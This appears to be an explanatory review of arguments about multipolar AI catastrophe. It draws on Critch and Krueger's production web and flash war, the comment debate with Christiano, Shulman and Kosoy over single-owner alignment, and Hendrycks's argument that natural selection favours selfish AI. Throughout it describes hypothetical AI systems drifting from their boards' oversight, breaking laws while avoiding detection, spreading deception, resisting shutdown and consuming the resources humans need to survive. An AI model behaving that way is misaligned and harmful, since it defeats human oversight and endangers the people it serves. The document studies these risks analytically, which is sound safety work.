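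Critch and Krueger also described a small case of displacement without robots. Alice runs a business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay specialists to make their pages rank higher in search results, so she hires a firm to design her layout. When she falls further behind, the firm chooses her headlines too. Eventually it writes all her posts, and Alice, though still in business, has replaced herself as the blog's writer.

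Game theorists usually call a situation stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player would gain by changing strategy. Alice's case calls for a stronger condition, in which nobody would gain by replacing the player. Critch and Krueger borrowed the idea of a "program equilibrium", in which each side submits a computer program and doesn't want to replace it after seeing the other's. Humans may fail this test because they are slower than software, make worse decisions, or have minds that nobody can inspect. A human as capable and honest as a machine could still lose a contract to it because only the machine could prove its honesty. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to look for roles in which nobody would have much reason to replace a person, but they could offer only a trivial example, a game that pays the player for being human.

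Type 2c, enfeeblement, occurs when people become mentally or physically weaker because machines do so much for them. A generation that had never run a power station or checked a calculation might mismanage the dangerous technologies it inherited, and might not notice when an AI system was unsafe. Critch and Krueger proposed that societies track traits such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and physical health to detect any widespread decline. They admitted that existing research on how the internet and other media affect health was mostly observational, which makes it hard to identify causes.

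Competition can speed up enfeeblement, because people who lose their jobs also lose practice, and an office that does sums by hand will be slower than its rivals. But people could also grow weaker under a single world government with a single AI supplier, just because the help is convenient. Enfeeblement therefore depends much less on selection than displacement does.

### Purposes that do not survive copying

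The paper comes closest to evolutionary theory when it discusses AI systems that create other AI systems. Critch and Krueger call system B a "descendant" of system A if A creates it, whether intentionally, as somebody's tool or by accident. A has a "heritable purpose" if its own actions and the combined actions of its descendants serve the same purpose. A company has one if its subsidiaries, and their subsidiaries, all continue to serve its original mission. Critch and Krueger note that if an AI system ever caused human extinction, human civilisation would have failed to pass on the purpose of human survival.

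If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of keeping a concern for human survival, only about 36% of lineages still have it after twenty generations. This loss doesn't require selection, and in the Price equation it belongs to the term for the average difference between offspring and parent. Selection would speed up the loss if systems without the concern multiplied faster than systems with it. Critch and Krueger did not add selection to the argument, and they treated heritable purpose as a problem for engineers who build systems for a single owner.

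### A group walking to a restaurant

In March 2021, Critch published several detailed stories of extinction with many stakeholders in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Neither the paper nor a post he wrote in November 2020 had included one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert helped him with the central concept, the RAAP, which is a group process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

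Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted person hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and they may change along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

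He thought something similar might be true of dangerous AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the rules for everyone. So he saw this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people's separate choices lead to a good result. Some RAAPs are useful, and he hoped people would create more of those.

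### The production web

The main story in Critch's post begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to sell software that helps managers, and managers discover that the software can run their staff almost without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and energy, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops software that can also do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

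The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer follow the money. Goods become extremely cheap, and because American competition law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, nobody can make a legal case against the companies. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

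In another version, companies automate engineering first. They buy software that writes code, use it to build programs that negotiate with customers, and only later automate management. A third version starts with management again, but the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business. Governments also respond more actively, demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or become less important. Eventually no government can shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

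In each version, jobs disappear in a different order and different institutions fail to keep up, but automation increases and human control decreases. Critch offered two explanations of this outcome, which he considered compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. The first is that many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible, which suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against the exclusion or extinction of humans. The second is that competition to increase production gradually excluded people, which suggests reducing that competition and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thought both remedies were arguably necessary.

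Critch argued that a process this robust probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from some state, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes, so the economy returns to its course towards faster production. Over time, this pressure eliminates slower and less powerful production processes, and Critch gave humans as an example.

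### Flash wars and a flash economy

Critch called his shortest story a "flash war". Two countries build AI systems that watch each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack by threatening total destruction. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers read the warnings, but they have public orders to retaliate, so their involvement makes no difference. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

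More reliable systems would help. If each of the two has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm that starts the war, the chance of war within fifty years is about 63%. Halving the error rate reduces it to about 39%. But the danger also depends on the policy of answering a threat with a larger one, and Critch wanted people to see that policy as a cause alongside the malfunction.

He also told a fast version of the production web. A company invents a digital currency and releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses that run on software and make deals by themselves. Five exist after 30 days and dozens after 60. They learn to predict how human institutions behave, and they run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company.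 One of them then uses robots and about 100,000 carpenters to build 10,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted.

In the second year, three DAOs cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day until it runs out of resources. If none of them ran out, one factory would become more than a million in eight days. People again realise too late that nobody can stop the expansion.

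### Where the stories depend on selection

Critch wrote that competitive pressures would be "selecting for agents" that produce things more quickly, and companies in the production web largely meet Lewontin's conditions. Countries also largely meet them in the version with automated banks, where places with looser rules boom and others lose importance.

However, growth alone would be too slow for Critch's timetable. Suppose that 5 of 100 equally large companies automate completely and grow by 15% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. If no company changes its methods, the automated ones will make up half of the companies' combined size after about 32 years. In the story, most of the workers are gone within a few years, so most of the change must come from managers buying the software. Managers who copy successful rivals contribute to selection among business practices, but those who only foresee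 lower costs are responding to an incentive, which doesn't require practices to be inherited. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would adopt the most efficient methods as reliably as Critch assumed.

The final disaster is mainly a coordination failure. No company gains from the loss of oxygen itself, and each causes only part of it, as with the polluting fish farms in "Meditations on Moloch". Selection would contribute if companies that spent money on protecting the air grew more slowly than the others. But the oxygen could also run out if they all grew at the same rate.

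In the fast version, one of the three factory-building DAOs expands faster than its rivals, and selection would normally allow it to displace them. Instead, the three agree to divide the Earth into sectors to avoid a conflict. The agreement protects the slower DAOs from the fastest one, but humans die because they are not a party to it.

The flash war involves no selection, because neither country needs to outgrow the other or copy its methods, and the war can start the first time a system fails. A RAAP is therefore a broader idea than selection. Selection can keep such a process going, but so can mutual fear, and in the restaurant example the wish to eat together is enough.

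Another form of selection happens before the companies compete, when developers train new software to behave profitably. Critch wrote that the companies' real objectives are the large, opaque networks of parameters produced by this training. People later discover that these objectives conflict with human survival. His stories therefore include some misaligned systems and are not pure examples of machines that faithfully obey their owners.

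### Structural risk

One of the ideas Critch credited was "structural risk". Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Those categories draw attention to malicious people, faulty systems and careless engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that a technology can do harm even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended, because it changes the situation in which people make decisions.

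Their historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a large war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself and no AI system took part in the fighting.

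Structure can also cause accidents that look ordinary. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

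Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that in such cases the risk may stay almost the same if only one agent behaves differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. This is very close to Critch's idea. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a January 2022 post written with Jess Whittlestone, describes one of its points as essentially the same as a RAAP. Critch complained that Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid little attention to the control loops that keep such processes going.

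The term "structural" also affects whom people blame. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observed that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, while "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That description fits the Uber case poorly, since somebody switched off the brake, but a structural explanation can be correct without excusing anyone.

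### The rest of Critch's list

Critch named about a dozen predecessors. Some had described competitive pressure. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had written about AI companies that lower their safety standards to keep up with one another, and Alexander had described an "ascended economy". Later research had added that companies sometimes compete to raise standards instead, and that competition may differ between industries. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) had dealt with societies that cannot escape bad arrangements. Katja Grace had imagined an exchange in which "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future", an outcome that requires both a selfish owner and a misaligned system.

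The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Critch added that people often repair such systems by connecting the parts even more closely, a habit he also regarded as a RAAP. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had recommended learning from organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Critch and Krueger had given air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers as examples of such organisations in their own paper. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed a market in which companies would compete to provide good regulation, and Critch endorsed this as a process that might protect society.

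The list omits Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes and Hanson's economy of ems, although Critch and Krueger had cited both authors' books a year earlier. Critch was looking for work on processes that do not depend on particular agents, much of which had come from the social sciences and the humanities. He complained that there was almost no overlap between researchers who thought in technical terms about extinction from AI and those who thought that way about group processes. The second group was large and growing. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train several AI systems in a shared environment, were already studying how alliances form and how common resources run out, but few of them wrote about extinction.

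Critch did not count researchers or papers, so this was an informed impression. He saw one important exception, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), which Dafoe wrote with DeepMind researchers who had strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. Critch hoped for more such collaborations, and pointed out that one of these researchers, Leibo, was not on DeepMind's existing safety team.

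## Would aligning each system with its owner prevent multipolar failure?

Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that aligning each system with its owner ("single-single alignment") would prevent most multipolar failure, and Critch disagreed. The four argued about this in the comments under Critch's stories, which he had published on 31 March 2021. If good single-single alignment is enough, competition among companies matters mainly because it tempts them to use badly aligned systems. Otherwise, selection among companies and states is a separate danger that needs its own remedies.

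### Why would the shareholders lose out?

Christiano asked when the automated companies in the production web of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* stop working for their owners. Suppose an aligned program runs a steel company, automates every job, buys robots from other automated companies and reinvests nearly all its profit to pay larger dividends later. This could serve the shareholders well. But they will eventually ask for their money, or for food, and the story can end in extinction only if the program refuses, which Christiano saw no reason for it to do.

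He considered two explanations. The aligned program might have handed the company over to an unaligned one, but that would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or the company might have to put everything into staying competitive, but he asked why it couldn't gather resources as fast as its rivals and still let the shareholders decide how to use them.

He was also puzzled that, in the ending, the companies build factories and generate electricity while people run out of oxygen. Programs that cared about their owners would put the same effort into air and water. They would also have good reason to warn their boards, since the disaster would defeat their own aims too. It similarly seemed to Kosoy that the programs in the stories weren't aligned with the people who owned or used them.

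Another reader doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, sometimes by polluting the town where the shareholders live. They can also harm shareholders who own stock in a rival. Someone with $1,000 of shares in each of two competing companies would lose $900 overall if the first gained 10% by bankrupting the second. A program could therefore do exactly what a company wants and still harm the company's owners.

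### A board that stops checking

Critch answered with a more detailed account of how a board might lose control of an automated chief executive that follows its instructions throughout. At first the program meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to hold fewer of them. The program may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board replies that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

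Critch therefore preferred to treat alignment as a quantity rather than something a system either has or lacks, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If every decision preserves 99.99% of the remaining alignment, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that the errors build up and nobody corrects them. Critch acknowledged that a system close enough to perfect alignment might instead move closer by itself, but he doubted this would happen except very near perfection, if at all.

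Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he placed the automated chief executive very low on the scale. He considered a program that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment, and he expected this outcome if companies deployed the machine learning of 2021 without any progress on alignment. He compared the program to someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only if you check every day. A well-aligned program would keep doing what the board wants between meetings, so the board would not have to choose between speed and control.

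One reader suspected that Christiano and Critch were picturing different meetings. If a small team can correct the program in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why the board gives up such an easy safeguard. Misalignment is the more natural explanation if the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the program. The reader guessed that Christiano expected such checks to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still take too much time.

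They also disagreed about when companies would release a system. Critch expected a company to wait until the system was reliable enough to improve the company's own position, a lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems. Christiano thought this fitted badly with Critch's earlier claim that reliability was almost the only factor in such decisions. They left the question open, partly because companies keep many of their plans confidential.

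### How fast would careless companies win?

Critch's answer also included a selection argument. He thought that organisations that plan to use their resources only to acquire more tend to win against those that also care about, for example, good relationships between parents and children. Christiano accepted that such selection exists but thought it would be extremely slow. He imagined saving 95% of his income in a world that saves 99% on average. He wrote that his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

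Under the simplest assumptions it falls by less. Suppose that everyone earns the same return r, that savings rates stay constant, that returns compound continuously, and that nobody taxes or steals. Suppose also that the saver is too small to affect the average. His wealth then grows at 0.95r and the economy at 0.99r. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, his share has changed by a factor of

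G^(0.95/0.99) / G = G^(−0.0404).

For G = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the saver's share falls by 31% while he becomes almost 6,900 times richer. Halving his share would take growth of about 28 million-fold. Christiano didn't show his working, but he would get a half if the saver lost 5% of his share in each of the roughly 13 doublings of the economy. With equal returns, the loss per doubling is only about 2.8%. The correction helps Christiano's case, because it means selection is even slower than he estimated.

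The result is very different if concern for people slows growth more. Suppose the saver's wealth grows at 80% of the average rate, perhaps because a human board still reviews important decisions. After the same 10,000-fold growth his share is

10,000^(−0.2) ≈ 0.16

of what it was, and it has already halved by the time the economy has grown 32-fold. This saver also becomes much richer, by a factor of nearly 1,600. But if influence depends on relative wealth, he has lost most of it.

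Christiano thought that keeping people safe and as well off as they are today would take little from such a large economy. Critch agreed about the long run but worried about the early years, when indifference to human values might bring a larger advantage.

Both could be right, because a fixed bill sets a company back once, while slower growth puts it further behind every year. Suppose two companies each start out earning $100 million a year and reinvest their income at the same return, but one first spends a fixed $20 million a year on people. By the time the rival has grown 10,000-fold, the company with the bill is 80% of its size and the ratio has almost stopped changing. If it instead spent a fifth of its income every year, it would be 16% of its rival's size by then. Feeding a fixed number of people is like the fixed bill, whereas waiting for their approval may slow the company's growth.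 The single setback can still be large, since people today consume most of what the economy produces. With a fixed bill of $90 million, the company would end up a tenth of its rival's size.

Christiano asked where the larger advantage would come from. Critch replied with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both hope to preserve human values. A group within A begins to put efficiency ahead of everything else, so gradually that no leader sees a reason to call a meeting with B. The group makes A more productive, and B copies its methods to keep up, so such groups now have influence in both cultures. They want the same simple thing, more power, so they cooperate easily. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values might outcompete groups whose members want different things.

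Christiano asked why the group had got ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also doubted the cooperation, and gave the example of American and Chinese companies that make widgets. An American company that freely shares its methods with Chinese rivals does worse than one that charges for them, so selection works against it. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained.

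Christiano's objection is strong, because competition favours companies that increase their own profits and influence, and gives them no reason to make sacrifices for production in general. But Critch's story doesn't require cooperation. Even if the two groups remain bitter rivals, B loses human values if it can keep up only by copying methods that leave no room for them. This depends on the methods bringing a real advantage, which Critch never measured.

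Christiano added that governments already tax high savers and give the money to low savers, which easily outweighs the effect in his example. Countries with low taxes might gradually gain ground, but war redistributes property much faster. So if competition did serious harm, he expected the harm to come through war, insecure property or a race into space, and he thought people should work on treaties to prevent these.

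### Could the systems arrange the cooperation themselves?

Kosoy restated Critch's argument in a form she thought had merit. In her version, any method of alignment reduces a system's capability, so uncooperative systems that compete with one another must either go out of business or give up alignment to become more capable. Cooperative systems could make deals that allow all of them to stay aligned. Because such deals are profitable, companies would want cooperative systems as soon as researchers knew how to build them, and governments would have to restrain only the few who irrationally refused. On this view, research on cooperation prevents the catastrophe.

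Kosoy objected that people with aligned systems could ask the systems to do the research. Even systems that started out uncooperative would have a reason to change if they saw a small chance that their rivals would too. Suppose a system commits to cooperate with any rival that makes the same commitment, and to compete with the rest. If 1% of rivals do the same, and cooperation with each of them is worth $100 million, the commitment is worth an average of $1 million per rival. It costs almost nothing when a rival refuses. The systems would need a way to check one another's commitments, or a dishonest rival could exploit them. Kosoy concluded that solving single-single alignment could plausibly be enough, although she wanted more research on the question.

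Another reader asked why the automated chief executive in Critch's story wouldn't do this openly. It could explain the danger to its board, propose an agreement and approach other companies, where many of the programs would have reached the same conclusion.

Critch thought that two programs could easily settle a price or a delivery date, but that a promise to safeguard human values would be much harder to agree on, because it is harder to write down and may conflict with production. Companies might therefore keep making deals that increase output while failing to make the ones that would protect people. For this reason, he wanted more researchers to study bargaining, and he cited self-enforcing blockchain contracts as a technical invention that changes how people cooperate. He suspected, though, that the subject would remain neglected for at least another three to five years.

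Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But he expected its problems to resemble those that people already have with one another, and thought improving cooperation among existing institutions would generally be more useful than experiments with groups of AI systems.

Kosoy herself raised a harder case, in which aligned systems have to compete with unaligned ones that somebody has already released. The unaligned systems might have no reason to accept an agreement that protects people, so the aligned ones would have to be just as capable despite the limits that safety imposes. She suspected that strict parity was impossible and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. If she was right, even a perfect method of alignment would fail unless most developers used it early enough.

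### Shulman's few powerful states

Shulman pointed out that companies compete in a world with governments. In 2021 he put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. (The world figure seems to allow for lower prices in poorer countries while the others do not, so the comparison probably understates these states' share.) He thought that computing and AI were even more concentrated.

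These states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If a government's own AI is aligned just well enough not to "blatantly lie" about an approaching extermination, it would warn leaders that war, or countries that let AI companies do as they like, could kill everyone, including them. Within each country, AI advisers would help the government detect and stop a company whose products were trying to overthrow it. Internationally, only a handful of governments would need to agree on a slowdown, and they could accept a large economic cost and still stay ahead of smaller powers.

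Shulman thought they would also be strongly motivated to agree. He compared their position to avoiding nuclear war, where a leader who makes the wrong decision may die within hours, and contrasted it with climate policy, where much of the benefit goes to strangers. His one exception was that if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers in weapons or AI before the superpowers could stop them, there would be too many parties for an easy bargain.

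Critch asked whether Shulman was saying that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom, and gave his own estimates. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI control and safety this century at 10% or more. He gave the same figure for a version in which the cultures gradually relax their control until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harmful outcomes and governments were pressuring technology companies.

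These numbers show what worried Critch most, but not whether alignment would be enough. Shulman could accept the 10% and still say most of it came from misaligned systems. He thought a robot rebellion might well include software from several companies or countries. One developer might release a rogue system that outcompeted the others because it had none of the burdens of alignment. Competition would then have spread the system, but better alignment could still have prevented the disaster.

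Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found Critch's stories of competing boards very hard to imagine without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He wrote that reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk", and he expected the most important failures of coordination to come earlier, among the people developing AI.

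One reader tried to build a counterexample from Critch's flash war. In it, two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at this job. The systems persuade their leaders, without deceiving them, that automatic threats are the best way to deter an attack. A crisis triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman thought it implausible that governments would give such incompetent systems complete and irreversible control. He argued that an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear war should also be able to warn its owners how likely one was.

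The reader was less sure, because leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and wrongly assume that it was good at this one. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already studied how such systems behave in conflicts. Shulman's argument therefore requires advisers who are honest and know when they are likely to be wrong, and leaders who listen to them.

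### One disaster with two causes

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In an outer alignment failure, a system accurately pursues the measure its developers trained it on, but that measure differs from what people want. In Christiano's story, people carefully watch and correct their AI systems, which works for a while and then fails catastrophically. One reader saw the story as a more nuanced version of Part I of *What failure looks like*.

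Rohin Shah thought Critch's and Christiano's stories were quite similar. Critch presented the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination, while Christiano's title described it as a failure of alignment. Shah considered both failures essential, since fixing either one, or even making it much less severe, would leave neither story very plausible.

An example from another commenter helps to show why. The commenter imagined two AI systems that each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to their own control of resources. Each is mostly aligned, but the two might compete so ruthlessly that they ruin the Earth. To put numbers on this, suppose there are ten such systems and human welfare starts at 10 points. Any system that grabs resources lowers human welfare by 1 point but ends up with 10 more points of control than if it had held back. Grabbing therefore changes its own score by

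0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1.

All ten systems grab resources, and human welfare falls to zero. If control is measured only relative to the other systems, none of them has gained any. Each system's score is 9 points lower than if they had all held back.

Better alignment would prevent this. If each system put a weight of 5% on control, grabbing it would lower the system's score by 0.45, so none would do it. An agreement to hold back would work just as well, even if the weights stayed at 10%. It is therefore reasonable to blame the disaster on either misalignment or the lack of an agreement, depending largely on which would have been easier to fix.

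The example also shows a limit of single-single alignment. The 10% could come from the owners, who might care mostly about humanity but also want power over one another. The result would then be the same even though each system was perfectly aligned with its owner. Critch was right that alignment with each owner doesn't guarantee a good outcome for everyone. Christiano and his allies could reply that ten capable systems would be unlikely to miss an agreement worth 9 points to each of them. The commenter likewise thought that systems that bargained poorly would be worse at acquiring resources. And a system that acted only in ways its owner would approve of on reflection would not start such a contest.

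Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on intent alignment than on cooperation, but thought their own interests should matter more in the choice. Critch agreed emphatically. He had wanted more people to work on cooperation and had never asked alignment researchers to stop. The dispute about causes continued, and critics later made the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

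### Two cruxes

The answer depends first on how much a company's growth slows when it keeps its AI systems serving humans. If the systems stay faithful without supervision, the company can grow as fast as its rivals and needs only to set aside enough for people to live well. Selection against such companies would then be slow, as in Christiano's example. If the systems stay faithful only when people keep checking them, the checks take time, and careful companies could fall behind within a few doublings of the economy. So the success of alignment research largely determines how strong selection will be. Developers could measure part of the slowdown by comparing how much useful work a system does with and without human review.

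The second is whether aligned systems, or the governments they advise, can reach an agreement in time. Suppose that a careful group of countries grows at 80% of the rate of its rivals while it waits 14 years for an agreement, as the world did for the Montreal Protocol. If the rivals grow by 3% a year, the careful group loses about 8% of its size relative to them. If they double every year, it loses about 86%, and may no longer be strong enough to insist on anything. AI advisers might shorten the negotiations from years to days, but governments would still have to trust them enough to sign.

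## What did the arguments made after 2022 add?

The arguments made after 2022 added accounts of how competition affects AI systems themselves and why institutions might stop serving people. In March 2023 Hendrycks argued that natural selection would spread selfish traits among AI agents, so developers who built safe agents could lose ground to those who did not. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies, cultures and states could stop serving human interests even if every AI system did what its users asked.

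### The agent that may break the law

Hendrycks begins with two invented stories. In the hopeful one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI, and its researchers are trustworthy and have thought hard about safety. OpenMind sells the system at a reasonable price, so rivals have little reason to develop their own. One group's intentions therefore shape nearly all advanced AI, which leaves selection little to act on.

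In the other story, which he considers more realistic, many companies adapt many systems. They give each agent a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and rules for pursuing it. Most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a few tell theirs only to avoid getting caught breaking it. An agent with the looser rule has all the options of a strictly lawful agent and some extra ones, so it should usually do at least as well.

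Suppose a lawful agent earns $100 on every job, and on one job in a hundred an illegal method would bring in $300. Over 100 jobs, the lawful agent earns $10,000 and a rival willing to break the law earns $10,200. If the authorities catch a tenth of offences and fine each one $1,000, the rival still earns $100 more on average. If they catch more than a fifth, breaking the law earns less than obeying it, but a clever rival then obeys it and earns the same $10,000. Fines can remove the rival's advantage, but they give the lawful agent an advantage only if the rival misjudges its chances. Otherwise, the lawful agent has an advantage only if customers can tell the two apart and prefer the lawful one.

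Hendrycks does not estimate the size of such an advantage, but he stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, so frequent releases would help the unscrupulous agent spread sooner.

Managers also loosen their control in this story. After an agent's advertisements succeed for a year, a company stops giving it detailed instructions. Later, the company gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind, much as in Critch's production web.

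### Meeting the conditions for selection

Most of Hendrycks's case that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI is straightforward. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals want different things, and because a group of differing systems tends to make better decisions than a single system. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the last. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, since developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some systems propagate faster than others because they sell better and rivals imitate them.

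He gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome attracted users with new features, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users even though Microsoft had prevented people from removing it. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design had spread even to its rival's product.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and it could only play chess. AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had neither wanted nor predicted. At each step, developers gave up some transparency for better performance. This is good evidence that the most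 successful design isn't necessarily the safest, though it doesn't show that successful designs become selfish.

He concludes that natural selection among AIs is assured and that only its intensity is in doubt. However, his appendix states the conditions for selection more carefully, based on Godfrey-Smith, and this weakens his conclusion. A trait has to pass from one version to the next "without developmental bias", meaning without a systematic shift between parent and offspring. Developers who train deception out of each new model create a shift of this kind, which the Price equation also describes, so the conditions no longer guarantee that deception will spread.

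### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human being.

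His definition of selfishness also covers kindness among AIs. A worker bee that dies defending the hive protects relatives with much of the same genetic information, so its sacrifice helps that information spread. AIs that made sacrifices for similar AIs but ignored people would also count as selfish. Selfishness in this sense does not always mean seeking power or self-preservation, since an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring.

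Such a broad definition makes the argument easier to prove but less alarming. If a program that replaces typists counts as selfish, then selfish AIs will certainly spread, just as word processors, which were selfish in the same sense, did. To establish the dangers he describes, Hendrycks has to show that selection also favours deception and resistance to shutdown.

He gives several reasons to expect this. Developers reward models for answers that people believe are true, so a model can do well by telling users what they expect to hear. A company is less likely to switch off a system its daily work depends on than one it can easily do without. People may also object to losing an AI that is charming or imitates a dead relative. These traits could spread because of how people react to them, even if no AI plans anything.

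### Why human altruism may not protect people

Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks therefore considers whether each of the main explanations of cooperation would lead AIs to treat people well.

Reciprocity works when the recipient of a favour can return it, or when a good reputation attracts help from others. It could protect people as long as AIs gain something from them. Humans often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return.

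Kin selection explains sacrifices for relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, an altruistic trait can spread if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b the benefit to the recipient, and c the cost to the giver. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a sacrifice that costs 1 unit and brings a sibling 3 units passes the test (1.5 > 1). Between an AI and a human r is about zero, so no benefit would be large enough. (Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Between two copies of the same AI r is about 1, so kin selection would make AIs favour one another.

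Groups whose members cooperate can defeat groups whose members do not. But a mixed group of people and AIs would beat a group of AIs only if the people contributed something. Members of a group can also cooperate with each other while being hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees do.

Hendrycks identifies three assumptions behind the hope that more intelligent AIs will discover that harming people is wrong: that reasoning can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 34%. He adds that AIs following existing moral theories might still be bad for people. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might replace people with machines that need less space and energy. A Kantian AI, which respects any being that can reason,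 might refuse to kill people without caring whether their lives went well.

These explanations of cooperation are about creatures that nobody designed. AI developers can try to build concern for people directly into their systems, and several of the same paper's remedies depend on their doing so.

### Changing which AIs succeed

Hendrycks expects no single safeguard to be enough, so he proposes several with different weaknesses. He suggests a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one moral theory. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Suppose utilitarians have 40% of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists have 30% each. The utilitarians might want to replace people with machines, while the Kantians would want to keep people alive but care less about their happiness. They could agree to keep people alive and make them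 as happy as possible.

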